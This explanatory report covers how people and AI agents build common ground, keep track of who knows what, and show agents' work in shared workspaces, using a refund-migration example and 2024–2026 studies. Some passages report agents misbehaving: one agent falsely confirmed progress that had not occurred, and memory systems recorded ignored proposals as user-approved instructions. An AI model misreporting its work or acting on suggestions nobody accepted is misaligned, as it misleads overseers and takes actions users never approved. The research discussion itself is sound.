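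Reviewability is the easiest of these to misjudge. Suppose Ana does tell the agent to leave the Canadian refunds alone, and it repeats the instruction correctly. The agent then spends hours on other work, and the software compacts the conversation. The summary keeps the instruction to move refunds but drops the exception. Ana can still scroll up and read both messages, but they no longer affect what the agent does. Two people who write to each other share a transcript that either can reread. The agent would need a tool to search the saved trace, and even then it would have no particular reason to look.

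When a medium lacks one of these features, some ways of grounding become harder. Clark and Brennan distinguish eleven costs of grounding. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing a message, and the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it. Both bear the costs of starting up, delays, asynchrony (being unable to time a response precisely), changing speakers, showing things, faults and repairs.

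The effort of establishing common ground is divided unevenly between a person and an agent. An agent can write a page in seconds, but a person needs minutes to read and understand it, so the effort of writing does little to keep the agent's messages short. Starting a new session takes work because somebody has to supply background that a colleague would remember. To show the agent something, the person has to paste it or name the file, since pointing does not work. The person has few natural chances to take a turn while the agent is working, and an "uh huh" in the middle of its reply would arrive too late to mean anything. Long pauses cause little trouble, though, because the agent reads nothing into them while the person thinks about wording.

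Misunderstandings do more harm and are harder to repair when a message leads straight to action. Mishearing a word in conversation usually takes a turn or two to fix, but if an agent misses an exception in its instructions, somebody may have to reverse payments. Clark and Brennan predict that people will revise a message more before sending it when repairs are difficult, which is also sensible when instructing an agent.

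### When one side wrongly believes that common ground still holds

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues extended Clark's ideas from conversation to teamwork in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). They argue that people can coordinate only if they can predict one another, and that they base these predictions on common ground. This includes what people brought to the job, what has happened in everyone's view since, and the current state of the work. Participants also enter into a "basic compact", a usually unspoken commitment to work together and help keep the coordination from breaking down. Because the work keeps changing, people have to maintain common ground as well as establish it, a point Surfing Complexity's *Designing like a joint cognitive system* (2021) emphasises in its summary. According to the blog, software engineers usually illustrate this with the improvised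 teams that respond to incidents.

Klein and colleagues describe a typical breakdown in which one person wrongly believes that a colleague knows something. The colleague does not realize he should know it, so he does not ask, and the first person takes the lack of questions as a sign that he knows. Ana's mistaken belief about the Canadian decision fits this pattern closely. Nothing in the agent's context window indicates that a decision is missing, so the agent asks no questions, and Ana becomes more confident the more smoothly it works.

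The breakdown after compaction is harder to catch because Ana's belief was justified when she formed it. She gave the instruction and the agent repeated it back, which is about as much evidence of understanding as grounding provides. A colleague who forgets the details of a decision often remembers that one was made and asks about it. A compaction summary does not normally list what it leaves out, so the agent may not know there is anything to ask about.

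The remedy is to ground the decision again before the agent acts on it, for example by asking it which refunds it will move next. If its answer includes the Canadian ones, Ana can correct the misunderstanding with one message. Jokinen and Traum note that correcting a mistake early in a conversation takes less time than correcting it later. In the refund job, early correction also leaves fewer payments to reverse.

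## How well language models establish common ground

When the refund agent repeats an instruction back to Ana, she takes the reply as evidence that it will follow the instruction. Language models write such replies easily. Researchers have tested whether models check understanding as people do, and whether agreements between a person and a model affect what the model does afterward.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues counted grounding acts, such as acknowledging a remark or asking what it means. Models produced fewer of these acts than people and tended to presume common ground rather than build it, according to a summary in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Shaikh's group later analysed conversation logs, including some from Bing Chat, and found that failures to establish common ground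 early in a conversation predicted poor performance later.

Those results come from older models. In more recent experiments, models often check a great deal, but not in the right places, and the checking does not make the work easier.

### Naming baskets over four rounds

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, adapted the picture-card experiment of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs to typed chat. A director again described pictures to a matcher, but the pictures showed 12 baskets, chosen because baskets have no obvious individual names, and the matcher also had a few extra baskets to choose from. The 89 pairs each played four rounds, producing 356 dialogues. Either a person or GPT-5.2 could be the director or the matcher, and the study covered all four combinations. The model had the full history of both partners' messages in its context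 window.

The table gives the average change from one round to the next. An asterisk marks a statistically significant trend.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy (points per round) | Turns per round | Words spent describing the baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4.0* | −4.1* | −36.6* |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 | −5.7* | −32.0* |
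| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85% | −15.3* | +0.2 | −37.3* |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | about 90% | −5.3* | −0.3 | −1.8 |

Only the human pairs got better and quicker together. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent", and human matchers mostly answered "done" or "got it".

Results were worst when the model directed a person. Accuracy started at 85% and fell 15 points a round, to roughly 40% by the fourth. After the first round, the model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. Some matchers asked clarifying questions at first and then seemed to give up. The model's descriptions got shorter, but it kept using new words for baskets it had already described, so no settled names emerged.

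When a person directed the model, the problem was effort, because these pairs needed more words and turns than any others in every round. The human directors still shortened their descriptions much as they would have with another person, but the model kept asking to confirm details. In one dialogue, the human director adopted the model's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket, yet in the last round the model still mentioned its red eyes, a detail that was no longer needed. People who had worked with the model rated its capability at 2.6 to 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.7 to 4.8 for human partners.

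GPT-5.2 confirmed almost every time, although the prompt had suggested that it confirm when necessary. This is a different fault from the one Shaikh's group found. Unlike people, GPT-5.2 did not match its checking to what was at stake.

The decline in accuracy that Zeng and colleagues found may occur only when the models' reasoning is switched off. They ran GPT-5.2 that way in the main experiment to keep the chat quick, then tested pairs of models with reasoning switched on, once or twice per setting. At medium effort, accuracy over the four rounds was 92%, 92%, 100% and 92%, without the decline seen in the main experiment. Zeng and colleagues take the lack of a steady rise as a sign that no common ground had formed, but a pair that starts at 92% has little room to improve. The models still wrote long, repetitive descriptions in the follow-up runs, so that finding looks sturdier.

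Other matching experiments broadly agree about mixed pairs, in which a person works with a model, but disagree about pairs of models. *TRACE* (2026) cites work by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds with tangram figures, while pairs of models, among them GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, formed no comparable conventions. Cameron Jones and colleagues (2026), whom Zeng and colleagues cite, ran 50 rounds in which the partners could not converse but learned after each choice whether it was right. Pairs of models and pairs of people both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording. Mixed pairs did poorly, even after a prompt told the model to write more concisely and more like a person. So models can settle on names with each other under some conditions, but not yet reliably with people.

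### A puzzle with and without a shared view

In the basket study, the director had only words to rely on. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, varied what the partners could see. In their puzzle, a Helper knows the target pattern and a Worker has 24 similar-looking pieces, four of which make up the pattern. The Helper tells the Worker which pieces to place and where. In half the sessions, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board with each message, and in the other half only the message. Forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. The pieces recurred from puzzle to puzzle, so pairs had a reason to agree on names for them.

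Human-AI pairs solved significantly more puzzles with the shared view, as human pairs had in earlier research, but accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition. Human pairs talk more when they cannot see each other's work, to make up for the missing information, but the human-AI pairs did not. Clarifying questions and corrections were rarer without the shared view. In one exchange, a person placed a piece and asked "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next instruction.

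Corrections did not carry over from one puzzle to the next either. One person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle because the model placed the same piece unrotated. People also adapted their wording to the model more than the model adapted its wording to theirs. For example, the software gave GPT-4.1 identifiers for the pieces, such as "ID 10", and people began to use them even though they had to look them up or remember them.

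Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings apply to GPT-4.1, released by OpenAI in April 2025, and that other models or prompts may behave differently. They also did not test human pairs themselves and compared their results with published ones. The findings still matter for teams because people working with GPT-4.1 caught errors by looking at the board, and conversation did little to replace that.

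Both experiments show that the direction of the information makes a difference. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal et al., 2024) also divides the difficulties by direction, into those of getting information from the agent to the user and those of getting it from the user to the agent, and adds four that affect both. A team could test an agent in each direction, since an agent that follows Ana's descriptions well may still describe its own work badly.

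### When agents talk to each other

Agents increasingly work with other agents as well as with people. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) examines whether two agents' information becomes more consistent when they talk. The agents, one controlling a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid, did chores in a simulated house. They started in different rooms, and each had information only about the parts of the house it had explored. Some pairs could exchange messages and others could not.

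Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured alignment by comparing the sets of things each agent had seen, then comparing them again after adding to each agent's set everything its partner had mentioned. The overlap of two sets is the number of things in both divided by the number in either. Suppose one agent has seen eight objects and the other six, with four in common. Their overlap is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. If the first agent mentions two objects that only it has seen, the second agent's set grows to eight, six of them shared, and the overlap rises to 0.6. If it instead mentions two objects that neither has seen, the second agent's set also grows to eight, but the overlap falls to 4 out of 12, or 0.33.

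With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 337 of 511 mentions referred to things that neither agent had seen, and only 59 gave the receiver new information. On average, messages lowered the overlap by 0.15 when all mentions were counted, but raised it by 0.19 when mentions of things neither agent had seen were excluded.

The messages did stop the agents getting in each other's way. Silent agents chose the same action on the same object in 94% of the steps where both made a choice, compared with under 2% for talking agents. But talking agents finished 53% of their tasks, against 71% for silent agents. Messages also lowered the completion rate with the other two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. When messages no longer used up a turn, the agents sent more than three times as many and finished still fewer tasks. In a typical failure, one agent proposed a plan involving an object neither had seen, the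 partner confirmed progress that had not occurred, and both stopped with the task unfinished. Ana and Ben do much the same when they assure each other that the agent has heard about Canada.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Most of Sonnet's success rates do not correspond to a whole number of the 80 tasks reported, and the measure assumes that an agent believes whatever its partner mentions. Some mentions of unseen objects may have been plans rather than errors. All three models are also old.

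*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) reports a related confusion in some models that read images. They mistook what two partners could both have been referring to for something the partners had established. This was clearest in the small model Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Keeping hold of what was agreed

Within one conversation, a model can reread the text, but teams need agreements that last longer and stay usable when someone refers to them indirectly ("the refunds we moved before the meeting"). Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) tested models on such references in *Frame of Reference* and compared ways of storing a dialogue's common ground. They note that without stored common ground, a system's acknowledgements and questions leave it unclear whether it has understood. Their laboratory's page, Articulab's *Conversational Grounding*, reports that summaries, chunks of dialogue and more structured records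 often lost the relations needed to work out what a speaker meant. Reinforcement learning on synthetic dialogues helped, but the task remained hard.

An agent's memory can also record a suggestion as if the user had agreed to it. Suppose the agent offers to cancel any refund older than 90 days, and Ana changes the subject without answering. If its memory file then says "cancel refunds older than 90 days", the agent will treat its own suggestion as an instruction in later sessions. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 160 simulated scenarios to test for this mistake. The assistant makes the same proposal in two versions of a conversation history, and the user accepts it in one and ignores it in the other. When a situation comes up weeks later in which the proposal would apply, the assistant should act in the first version and ask in the second.

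An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. The four models tested scored between 0.03 and 0.14 with the entire history in the context window. Dedicated memory systems did little better, with a best score of 0.23. One set-up (Qwen3.8-Flash with the memory system Mem0) acted on ignored proposals in 26% of cases, so much of its low score must come from other errors, such as asking again about something the user had already accepted.

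Chen and colleagues then added a label to each stored proposal showing whether the user had accepted it. Qwen's score rose from 0.09 to 0.34 and DeepSeek's from 0.07 to 0.41, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed near zero. With reasoning on, DeepSeek scored 0.73 with the labels and 0.16 with the plain history. DeepSeek was much better at using a record of what the user had accepted than at inferring it from the history.

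When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals that the user had ignored, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. Real conversations are less clear-cut than the benchmark. In a large collection of ChatGPT logs, users gave no response to 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly, such as by carrying on as if they agreed.

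These are mostly small, inexpensive models. The newest in these experiments seems to be the DeepSeek model that Chen and colleagues tested, whose technical report dates from September 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well people establish common ground with a flagship model from the second half of 2026. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra, but its experiment involved no people or dialogue. GPT-5.2 is the strongest model that researchers paired with people in these experiments, and more recent models may do better.

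### Proposed causes and the joint-action proposal

The first of three recurring explanations is training. Developers tune models to produce replies that raters prefer, often one reply at a time, which favours immediate, agreeable answers over questions. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür add that models learn from text conversations between two parties in a single session, with no physical objects to refer to and no consequences for mistakes. Yilun Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to form short, reusable names, and the models shortened their messages by up to 26%, which off-the-shelf models did not do spontaneously. Articulab reports that penalising replies that ignored a correction markedly improved medium-sized models. These results show that further training can repair the behaviour, but not that training caused it.

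Another explanation is that models have no lasting record of what both sides accepted. The basket study shows that a transcript is not enough, since GPT-5.2 had every earlier message and still behaved as if little had been settled. Chen and colleagues tested a "grounding layer" as a remedy. It records each proposal in a ledger, with who made it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and checks the ledger before any consequential action. With the full history available, the ledger and checks raised DeepSeek's score from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.49, which still leaves about half the pairs wrong. Part of the gain comes from the checks. Compared with a version that applied the same permission rules without a ledger, the full layer was better with DeepSeek in one memory system, but not significantly better with Qwen.

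İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Dialogue is the Plan*, propose a third cause: agents plan privately before they speak. In their example, one agent tells another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM, and the other replies "Confirmed". Each has assumed that they are in the same time zone. Both have carried out their own plans, using the conversation only to pass instructions and report results. İnan and colleagues want agents to treat conversation as joint action, forming the plan together as they talk. One party proposes, the other accepts or corrects, and only what both have accepted enters a shared record, kept separate from each agent's private memory. They also want evaluators to measure whether an agent raised an ambiguity before it acted, as well as whether the task succeeded.

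İnan and colleagues propose that agents treat asking as one of the actions they choose among and calculate explicitly whether to ask, as old dialogue systems did. An agent should ask when the probability of a misunderstanding times the harm from the resulting mistake exceeds the burden of asking. If a question takes two minutes of Ana's time and reversing a wrong batch of refunds takes five hours, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above two in 300, or about 0.7%. Asking before each of 1,200 transfers would still be absurd, because most would carry almost no risk.

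The rule works only if the agent can estimate the probability. The refund agent has no evidence of the Canadian decision, so it would put the risk near zero and carry on. A shared record helps if someone at the meeting writes the decision in it and the agent reads it before the next batch.

An agent's questions can also mislead people. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that grounding moves such as explaining a failure to understand strengthen people's trust that an agent is actively processing their input. In the basket study, the model sometimes asked for confirmation, got a proper answer and then picked the wrong basket. A person who has just answered a sensible question has less reason to check what the model does next.

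*Dialogue is the Plan* is a position paper, so the causes it proposes rest on argument and on other people's experiments. The household study counts against a simple version of its argument, because agents there could talk without penalty while they planned and did worse. İnan and colleagues could fairly answer that those agents had no shared record of what both had accepted, and that their own proposal is not unrestricted talk. Nobody has yet compared an agent built on their design with an ordinary one in a team of people.

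### Whether a person and a model can have common ground

Some would say that all these experiments look for something that cannot exist, because common ground requires mutual belief and a language model has no beliefs of the right kind, however well the conversation goes. Poelitz and colleagues share part of this doubt. They suggest that it may not make sense to aim for mutual belief with a model, because it can match a partner's wording just by continuing a pattern in the text. Articulab calls the result an "illusion of grounding", in which a model says "Okay, I got it" and nothing else changes.

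The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on what "the right kind" means. If it means conscious conviction, the conclusion would hold even for an agent that never broke an agreement. If it means a state that changes with the evidence and guides what the model does, the second premise can be tested, and the results are mixed. Articulab compared models' internal representations after a speaker corrected "chair" to "table". Larger models followed the correction, while smaller ones stayed closer to the withdrawn word. However, the low scores on accepted and ignored proposals suggest that models lack such a state.

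The functional reply defines common ground by whether each side can rely on the other when it acts, without reference to belief. Ana and the agent have common ground about Canada if she can plan on the agent leaving the Canadian refunds alone and the agent can plan on her having meant for it to do so. Poelitz and colleagues similarly look for evidence of grounding in coordinated action.

Reliance alone is too broad a test of common ground, since people also rely on door locks. In the experiment with GPT-6 Astra and other models, agents whose prompts never mentioned a partner found and used results that another agent had left in a shared store. After seeing such an entry in a list, agents read one in 213 of 215 trials, and in 280 of 286 trials of a second implementation. Their work fitted together, but they had agreed on nothing with each other. A better test requires the reliance to depend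 on what both sides have accepted. The agent leaves the Canadian refunds alone because Ana said so, would not have done so if she had ignored the suggestion, and stops doing so when she withdraws it.

With that addition, the sceptic and the functionalist predict different things, provided the sceptic means "belief" in the testable sense. Suppose Ana and the agent call the unmoved refunds "the stragglers", and the name is still in the agent's memory when Chloe takes over. An agent that keeps track of what it has established with whom will use the name with Ana and explain it to Chloe. One that only continues familiar text will treat them the same, using the name with both or neither. The sceptic expects better models to write increasingly convincing acknowledgements but still act in ways that don't follow from what the other person accepted. The functionalist expects this gap between acknowledgement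 and action to narrow task by task, and faster when the agent has a record of acceptance. The basket study fits the sceptic's expectation, at least for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, while DeepSeek's rise to 0.73 with labels fits the functionalist's.

Chen and colleagues' paired histories come close to the kind of test Keysar asked for, in which only the status of the information varies. Such tests are needed because, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) states, fluent interaction "does not establish shared understanding".

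If the sceptic means conscious belief, the positions predict the same behaviour and differ only over what an agreement with an agent means. A colleague who promised to leave the Canadian refunds alone and then moved them would owe Ana an explanation, and she could hold him to his promise. If the agent moves them, Ana still has to bring the refunds back and take responsibility for them herself.

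## Knowing who knows what

Common ground is what the members of a team know together. But a team also relies on knowledge that only one or two members have, which the others can use if they know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues described this arrangement in 1985 to explain how couples remember things. One partner may keep track of birthdays and the other of insurance, and each can ask the other. In *Transactive Memory* (1987), Wegner applied the idea to groups, and researchers have since used it to study software teams, air traffic controllers and anaesthetists.

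In a group with a transactive memory system, members hold different knowledge and share a directory of who knows what. They usually keep this directory in their heads rather than on paper.

### How the directory works

Wegner, Erber and Raymond explained the directory by comparing people with computers. Two computers with separate memories can share their contents if each keeps a short record of what the other stores. This works only while the records are up to date.

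*A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1995) names three processes that a group needs. The first is information allocation, which means giving each item to a particular member to remember. Suppose the old payment provider emails Ana about a change to its fees, and she forwards the email to Chloe, who works in finance, without learning the details herself. The second is directory updating, or learning who knows what. Ana remembers that Chloe has the new fees, and she tells Ben that Chloe has them. The third is retrieval coordination, as when a customer asks Ben about fees and he goes straight to Chloe.

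A team can remember more when its members remember different things. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each remember the same 20 payment rules, the team has 20 rules. If each remembers a different 20, the team has 60, and any member can reach all of them by also remembering who covers which kind.

Shared situation awareness requires members to have the same correct answer on the facts they all need, whereas members of a transactive memory do well by knowing different things, and the directory is the main thing they must have in common. Even a perfect directory would be useless if everybody in the refund team knew the same things. In *Transactive Memory Systems*, Lewis and Herndon (2011) therefore criticise researchers who define transactive memory as "a shared understanding of who knows what", because that definition leaves out the differences in knowledge and the processes that put them to use.

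*Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* proposes that transactive memory systems vary in accuracy (whether members are right about one another's expertise), sharedness (whether they agree about it) and validation (whether they take part in the system). On Tuesday evening, Ana and Ben both believe that the agent has the Canadian decision. Their belief is shared but inaccurate. Being unsure would have been safer, because one of them would probably then have told the agent.

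### The radio experiment and Lewis's three signs

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three. Those who had trained together stayed together, while the others met in new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

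People who train together also get to know one another, which could also contribute to this difference. The researchers had judges rate videotapes of the groups and concluded from the ratings that the advantage came mainly from transactive memory. They did not vary each possible cause separately, so this explanation is less certain than the difference itself. Still, Lewis and Herndon report that later laboratory and field research consistently linked transactive memory to better performance.

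The judges looked for three signs, which Kyle Lewis turned into a questionnaire for work groups in 2003. *Transactive memory systems scale for couples*, which adapts the questionnaire for romantic partners, defines them as specialisation, the extent to which members have unique knowledge; credibility, the extent to which they trust one another's knowledge; and coordination, the extent to which they can work together and access one another's expertise.

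These are signs of a transactive memory, not parts of it, and Lewis and Herndon warn that they are meaningful only in combination. A group can score highly on coordination because it follows a detailed schedule or a strict hierarchy. An agent that carries out every instruction promptly may also give a team a high coordination score, even if the team has no working directory of who knows what.

Not every team needs a transactive memory. Lewis and Herndon describe emergency response groups that performed well without its usual features, although their tasks, goals and members kept changing. They predict that a transactive memory helps most when the work divides into parts, the members share a goal and there is a demonstrably correct answer, all of which are true of the refund job.

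### An agent as a member, a store or a directory

Whether an AI system can belong to a transactive memory depends on its role. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* separates what group members know from their beliefs about who knows what. An agent can contribute to either, or it can maintain the team's knowledge store.

Other team members rely on the agent for some knowledge. In the refund job, it is the obvious one to ask which 700 refunds have moved. But "ask the agent" is an unreliable directory entry, because a later session may have only a brief note of the work. The entry should also point to the trace or the new provider's records.

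An agent can also store information that people leave for others to find. If somebody at Tuesday's meeting had recorded the Canadian decision in the agent's persistent memory, later sessions could have loaded it. A context file is a simple form of this storage.

An agent can act as a directory, telling people whom to ask even when it doesn't have the answer itself. If a colleague in the legal department wanted to know why some refunds were staying with the old provider, an agent with access to the calendar could name the people who attended the meeting.

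The table shows where the information was on Tuesday evening and whether the agent could have reached it.

| Information | Who or what has it | Could the agent get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which 700 refunds have moved | The trace and the new provider's records | Yes, with its tools |
| The customers' countries | The customer database | Yes, but it has no reason to look |
| The Canadian decision | Ana, Ben and the others at the meeting | Yes, by asking Ana, but it has no reason to ask |
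| What Ben has told customers | Ben | Yes, by asking him in their private thread |

The agent could have asked Ana about Canada, since she had given it the instruction and was at the meeting, but a better directory would not have made it ask. The people at the meeting were in a better position to act because they knew about both the new decision and the agent's job. Information allocation failed because nobody sent the decision to the agent, which was still acting on the old one. A directory of who knows what would not necessarily have prompted them to send it, because it does not list who needs what.

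### What makes agents awkward members

A team's understanding of an agent can become outdated as soon as the supplier updates the model. Lewis and Herndon describe a 2007 laboratory study in which groups developed a transactive memory and then had one member replaced. The groups tended to keep using the old system and did worse at an assembly task. When the experimenters coached them to reflect on what the group now knew, the problem disappeared, and they did better than groups whose membership had not changed.

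A model update resembles such an exchange, except that the new member has the old one's name and position, so people have little to remind them to check their expectations. A team could copy the remedy by giving the agent a few familiar tasks after each update and noting what it now does better or worse. The study involved only people, so whether this would help as much with an agent is unknown.

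An agent's expertise is also broad and uneven, which makes it hard to describe in a directory. People guess what their human colleagues know from whatever cues they have, including bad ones. In a 2003 study by Hollingshead and Fraidin, people used gender stereotypes to guess what their partners knew, and this affected how each pair divided up responsibility. Job titles are a better cue, but an agent that helps with everything does not really have one. "Payments: ask the agent" would be too coarse an entry, because the agent might write correct code for the payment provider's software but get the company's own refund limit wrong.

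Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work, 11 of them daily or almost daily. The participants generally trusted it to improve text whose content they had already checked, but not to supply facts. They kept using it and added their own checks. Meske and colleagues suggest that people's directories of who knows what now include "trust markers", which record that a source is useful but needs verification. Such markers make more sense than a single rating for the whole agent.

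The participants also said that the AI system did not know what they were good at, or knew it only within one conversation. One said, "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again." Colleagues remember what one another work on and sometimes ask questions unprompted. Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI has no lasting metamemory, their term for knowledge of who knows what.

That conclusion is too general, because an agent with persistent memory could keep a note such as "Chloe handles fees" between sessions. Whether an agent forgets depends on how the team sets it up. The other half of the complaint is harder to fix, since an agent with the note must still recognise which questions should go to Chloe. The study also relies on short interviews (29 minutes on average) with people who mostly described a chat assistant that only answered questions.

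### Do people stop learning what their colleagues know?

Meske and colleagues' participants often turned to AI before they turned to another person. If this becomes a habit, it could weaken people's shared directory of who knows what. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) argues that software teams keep their transactive memory current by consulting one another, so developers who ask an AI system instead may lose track of what their colleagues know. The paper's model of how AI adoption affects teams predicts that any link between AI use and knowledge problems will be explained by how often colleagues consult one another.

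The argument is plausible because asking a colleague does more than answer the question. If Ben asks Chloe about the refund limit, he learns the limit and also that Chloe is the person who knows it. Chloe learns that support staff are unsure about it and may write to all of them. If Ben asks the agent instead, he learns only the limit, and Chloe doesn't find out that support staff are unsure.

An earlier result suggests a second kind of loss. According to Meske and colleagues, Fügener and colleagues found in 2021 that AI advice made people more accurate but reduced each person's unique knowledge. Small groups benefited, but larger groups could do worse because their members had become more alike. In the earlier example, this would move the team from 60 different rules back towards 20. The finding predates today's agents, but the risk may have grown now that team members often consult the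 same model.

The evidence is mixed. In 2023, Bienefeld and colleagues studied intensive-care teams that had access to an AI diagnostic system. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), teams that drew on the system's knowledge came up with more new hypotheses and their members spoke up more often, but only if the teams were already performing well. Good teams may make better use of any source, so this does not show that the AI system improved them, though it does show that people can use one and still talk to each other.

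It is hard to find controlled experiments from 2024 to 2026 that measure a team's knowledge of who knows what before and after it starts using an agent. Akgun and Toker have adapted Lewis's questionnaire for people who use generative AI, adding questions about how well they believe the system can think and remember. But Lewis and Herndon pointed out a weakness in questionnaires of this kind, which is that a team can coordinate well without knowing who knows what. Meske and colleagues' participants, for example, described their relationship with AI as that of a boss and an employee, and a hierarchy can produce good coordination on its own.

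A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask every member of a team whom they would go to about each of ten topics, compare the answers with who really knows, and repeat the questions after six months. If they gave an agent to a randomly chosen half of the teams, they could compare how accuracy changed in the two halves to see whether the agent had weakened members' knowledge of who knows what.

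### Why a shared store is not enough

Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, propose that software teams keep a persistent store of decisions, the reasons for them, session summaries and discoveries. Every agent reads it at the start of a session and writes to it at the end. The store holds summaries rather than transcripts, lets agents retrieve only what they need for a task, and works with any agent or tool.

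Their example also concerns refunds. An engineer and an agent agree on how to stop a repeated request from paying a customer twice, and the decision goes into the store. The next morning, the engineer opens a new session, possibly with a different agent, and continues the work without explaining the decision again. Later, another agent building a related feature finds the decision and does not contradict it.

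Díaz and colleagues write that the store's role "resembles" transactive memory. This is partly right, because Wegner's theory always included books and notes, which people use by remembering where to find things instead of the things themselves. But Díaz and colleagues describe transactive memory as shared knowledge that does not depend on any one person's memory, which leaves out both the differences between members and the directory. If every agent reads the same store, their knowledge becomes more alike, which is useful but closer to shared awareness than to transactive memory.

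A store also cannot hold everything people know. *Hivemind* (2026) favours AI memory for organisations but accepts that such memory captures only traces of tacit knowledge, the know-how people have gained from experience and not put into words. Someone who needs the rest has to find the person who has it.

The gap matters most when a search finds nothing. If the refund agent searches the store for "Canada" and gets no result, it can't tell whether the team has made no decision about Canada or nobody has written the decision down. A directory entry naming Ana as the person responsible for assigning refunds to providers would at least give the agent someone to ask.

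Díaz and colleagues include the beginnings of a directory elsewhere in their proposal. When an agent reaches a decision it cannot make, it stops and sends a question, with the options and their consequences, to "the responsible engineer", and the answer goes on record. Their written specifications also have owners, typically technical leads and architects for standing rules and a developer for each feature, whose names could tell an agent where to send its questions. But the agent consults someone only when it notices a gap, and the refund agent notices none. Díaz and colleagues invented their examples for illustration and call the framework a first step, not a validated theory, so its effect on real teams is unknown.

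Adding a directory to the store would take little work. Each entry needs a topic, the person responsible, a deputy and the date someone last confirmed it. The agent also needs a rule for using the directory, such as asking the responsible person before each large batch whether anything has changed. In the refund job, that question would show Ana that the agent does not have the Canadian decision.

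Keeping the entries correct is harder. *Hivemind* notes that directories of expertise go out of date and that organisations then quietly abandon them. It proposes AI systems that record knowledge automatically as people work. An agent could similarly maintain a directory from messages and file history, but it might mistake activity for responsibility. Ben probably writes the most messages about Canadian refunds, so an agent that counted messages would name him, although he has no authority to decide where the refunds go. Agents can suggest entries, but the person named should confirm each one.

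## Showing what an agent is doing in a shared workspace

A directory helps people find a colleague who knows something, but it doesn't show what that colleague is doing now. People in the same room mostly learn this by looking. Since the 1980s, designers of groupware, software that several people use together, have tried to give people at separate computers a similar way to see each other's work. The problem is harder with agents, because an agent's work is invisible unless software shows it.

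### Reports and shared feedback

Dourish and Bellotti (1992), in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, examined how the writing software of the time helped co-authors follow one another's work. Some systems relied on reports, such as the notes programmers typed to describe each change. Others relied on fixed roles. For example, if reviewers can comment but not edit, everyone knows they will not rewrite the text.

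Dourish and Bellotti objected to both fixed roles and written reports. Fixed roles get in the way because people swap jobs as they work. A report takes up its writer's time but mostly benefits others. The writer has to guess what readers will want to know, and readers get the report when the writer sends it rather than when they need it. Dourish and Bellotti preferred "shared feedback", in which the software records what people do and displays it in the document itself.

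They based this on a study of ShrEdit, an editor that let several people type in the same document at once. Four groups of three designers, each in a separate room with an audio or video link, spent 90 minutes planning an unstaffed post office. Designers often stopped typing to watch a colleague's text appear, then commented on it or went back to their own part. No group needed the software to assign roles. But the study had no comparison group that wrote reports, so they argued that shared feedback takes less effort but did not measure it. The designers also kept telling one another what they were about to change, so seeing the text did not replace talking.

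Nobody has to spend time writing an agent's report, but the other two objections still apply. The message "refunds moved" left out what Ben needed, and it arrived at noon on Tuesday, perhaps a day before a customer asked him about a refund. Suppose instead that each customer's record had a line such as "with the new provider since Tuesday 10:42, moved by the agent". Ben would see it when he opened the record to answer the customer. If the provider's software added the line, he would not have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

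Shared feedback can work even when people are not present at the same time. Dourish and Bellotti suggested extending change bars, the marks that some programs put beside edited text, to show who made a change and what kind of change it was. This suits agents well because they do much of their work while nobody is watching.

### What people keep track of

Gutwin and Greenberg's *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (2001) details what such displays should contain. It defines workspace awareness as an up-to-the-moment understanding of how another person is interacting with a shared workspace, and treats it as a special case of situation awareness in which the "situation" is other people's activity.

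People gather this information by watching each other act, seeing objects change, and communicating. When an airline captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, the first officer can tell what has happened without being told. Air traffic controllers in Calgary learned what a colleague had done when an aircraft's label changed from "approaching" to "landed". Communication includes remarks that people overhear or mutter to nobody in particular, such as "I'm going to cut this article".

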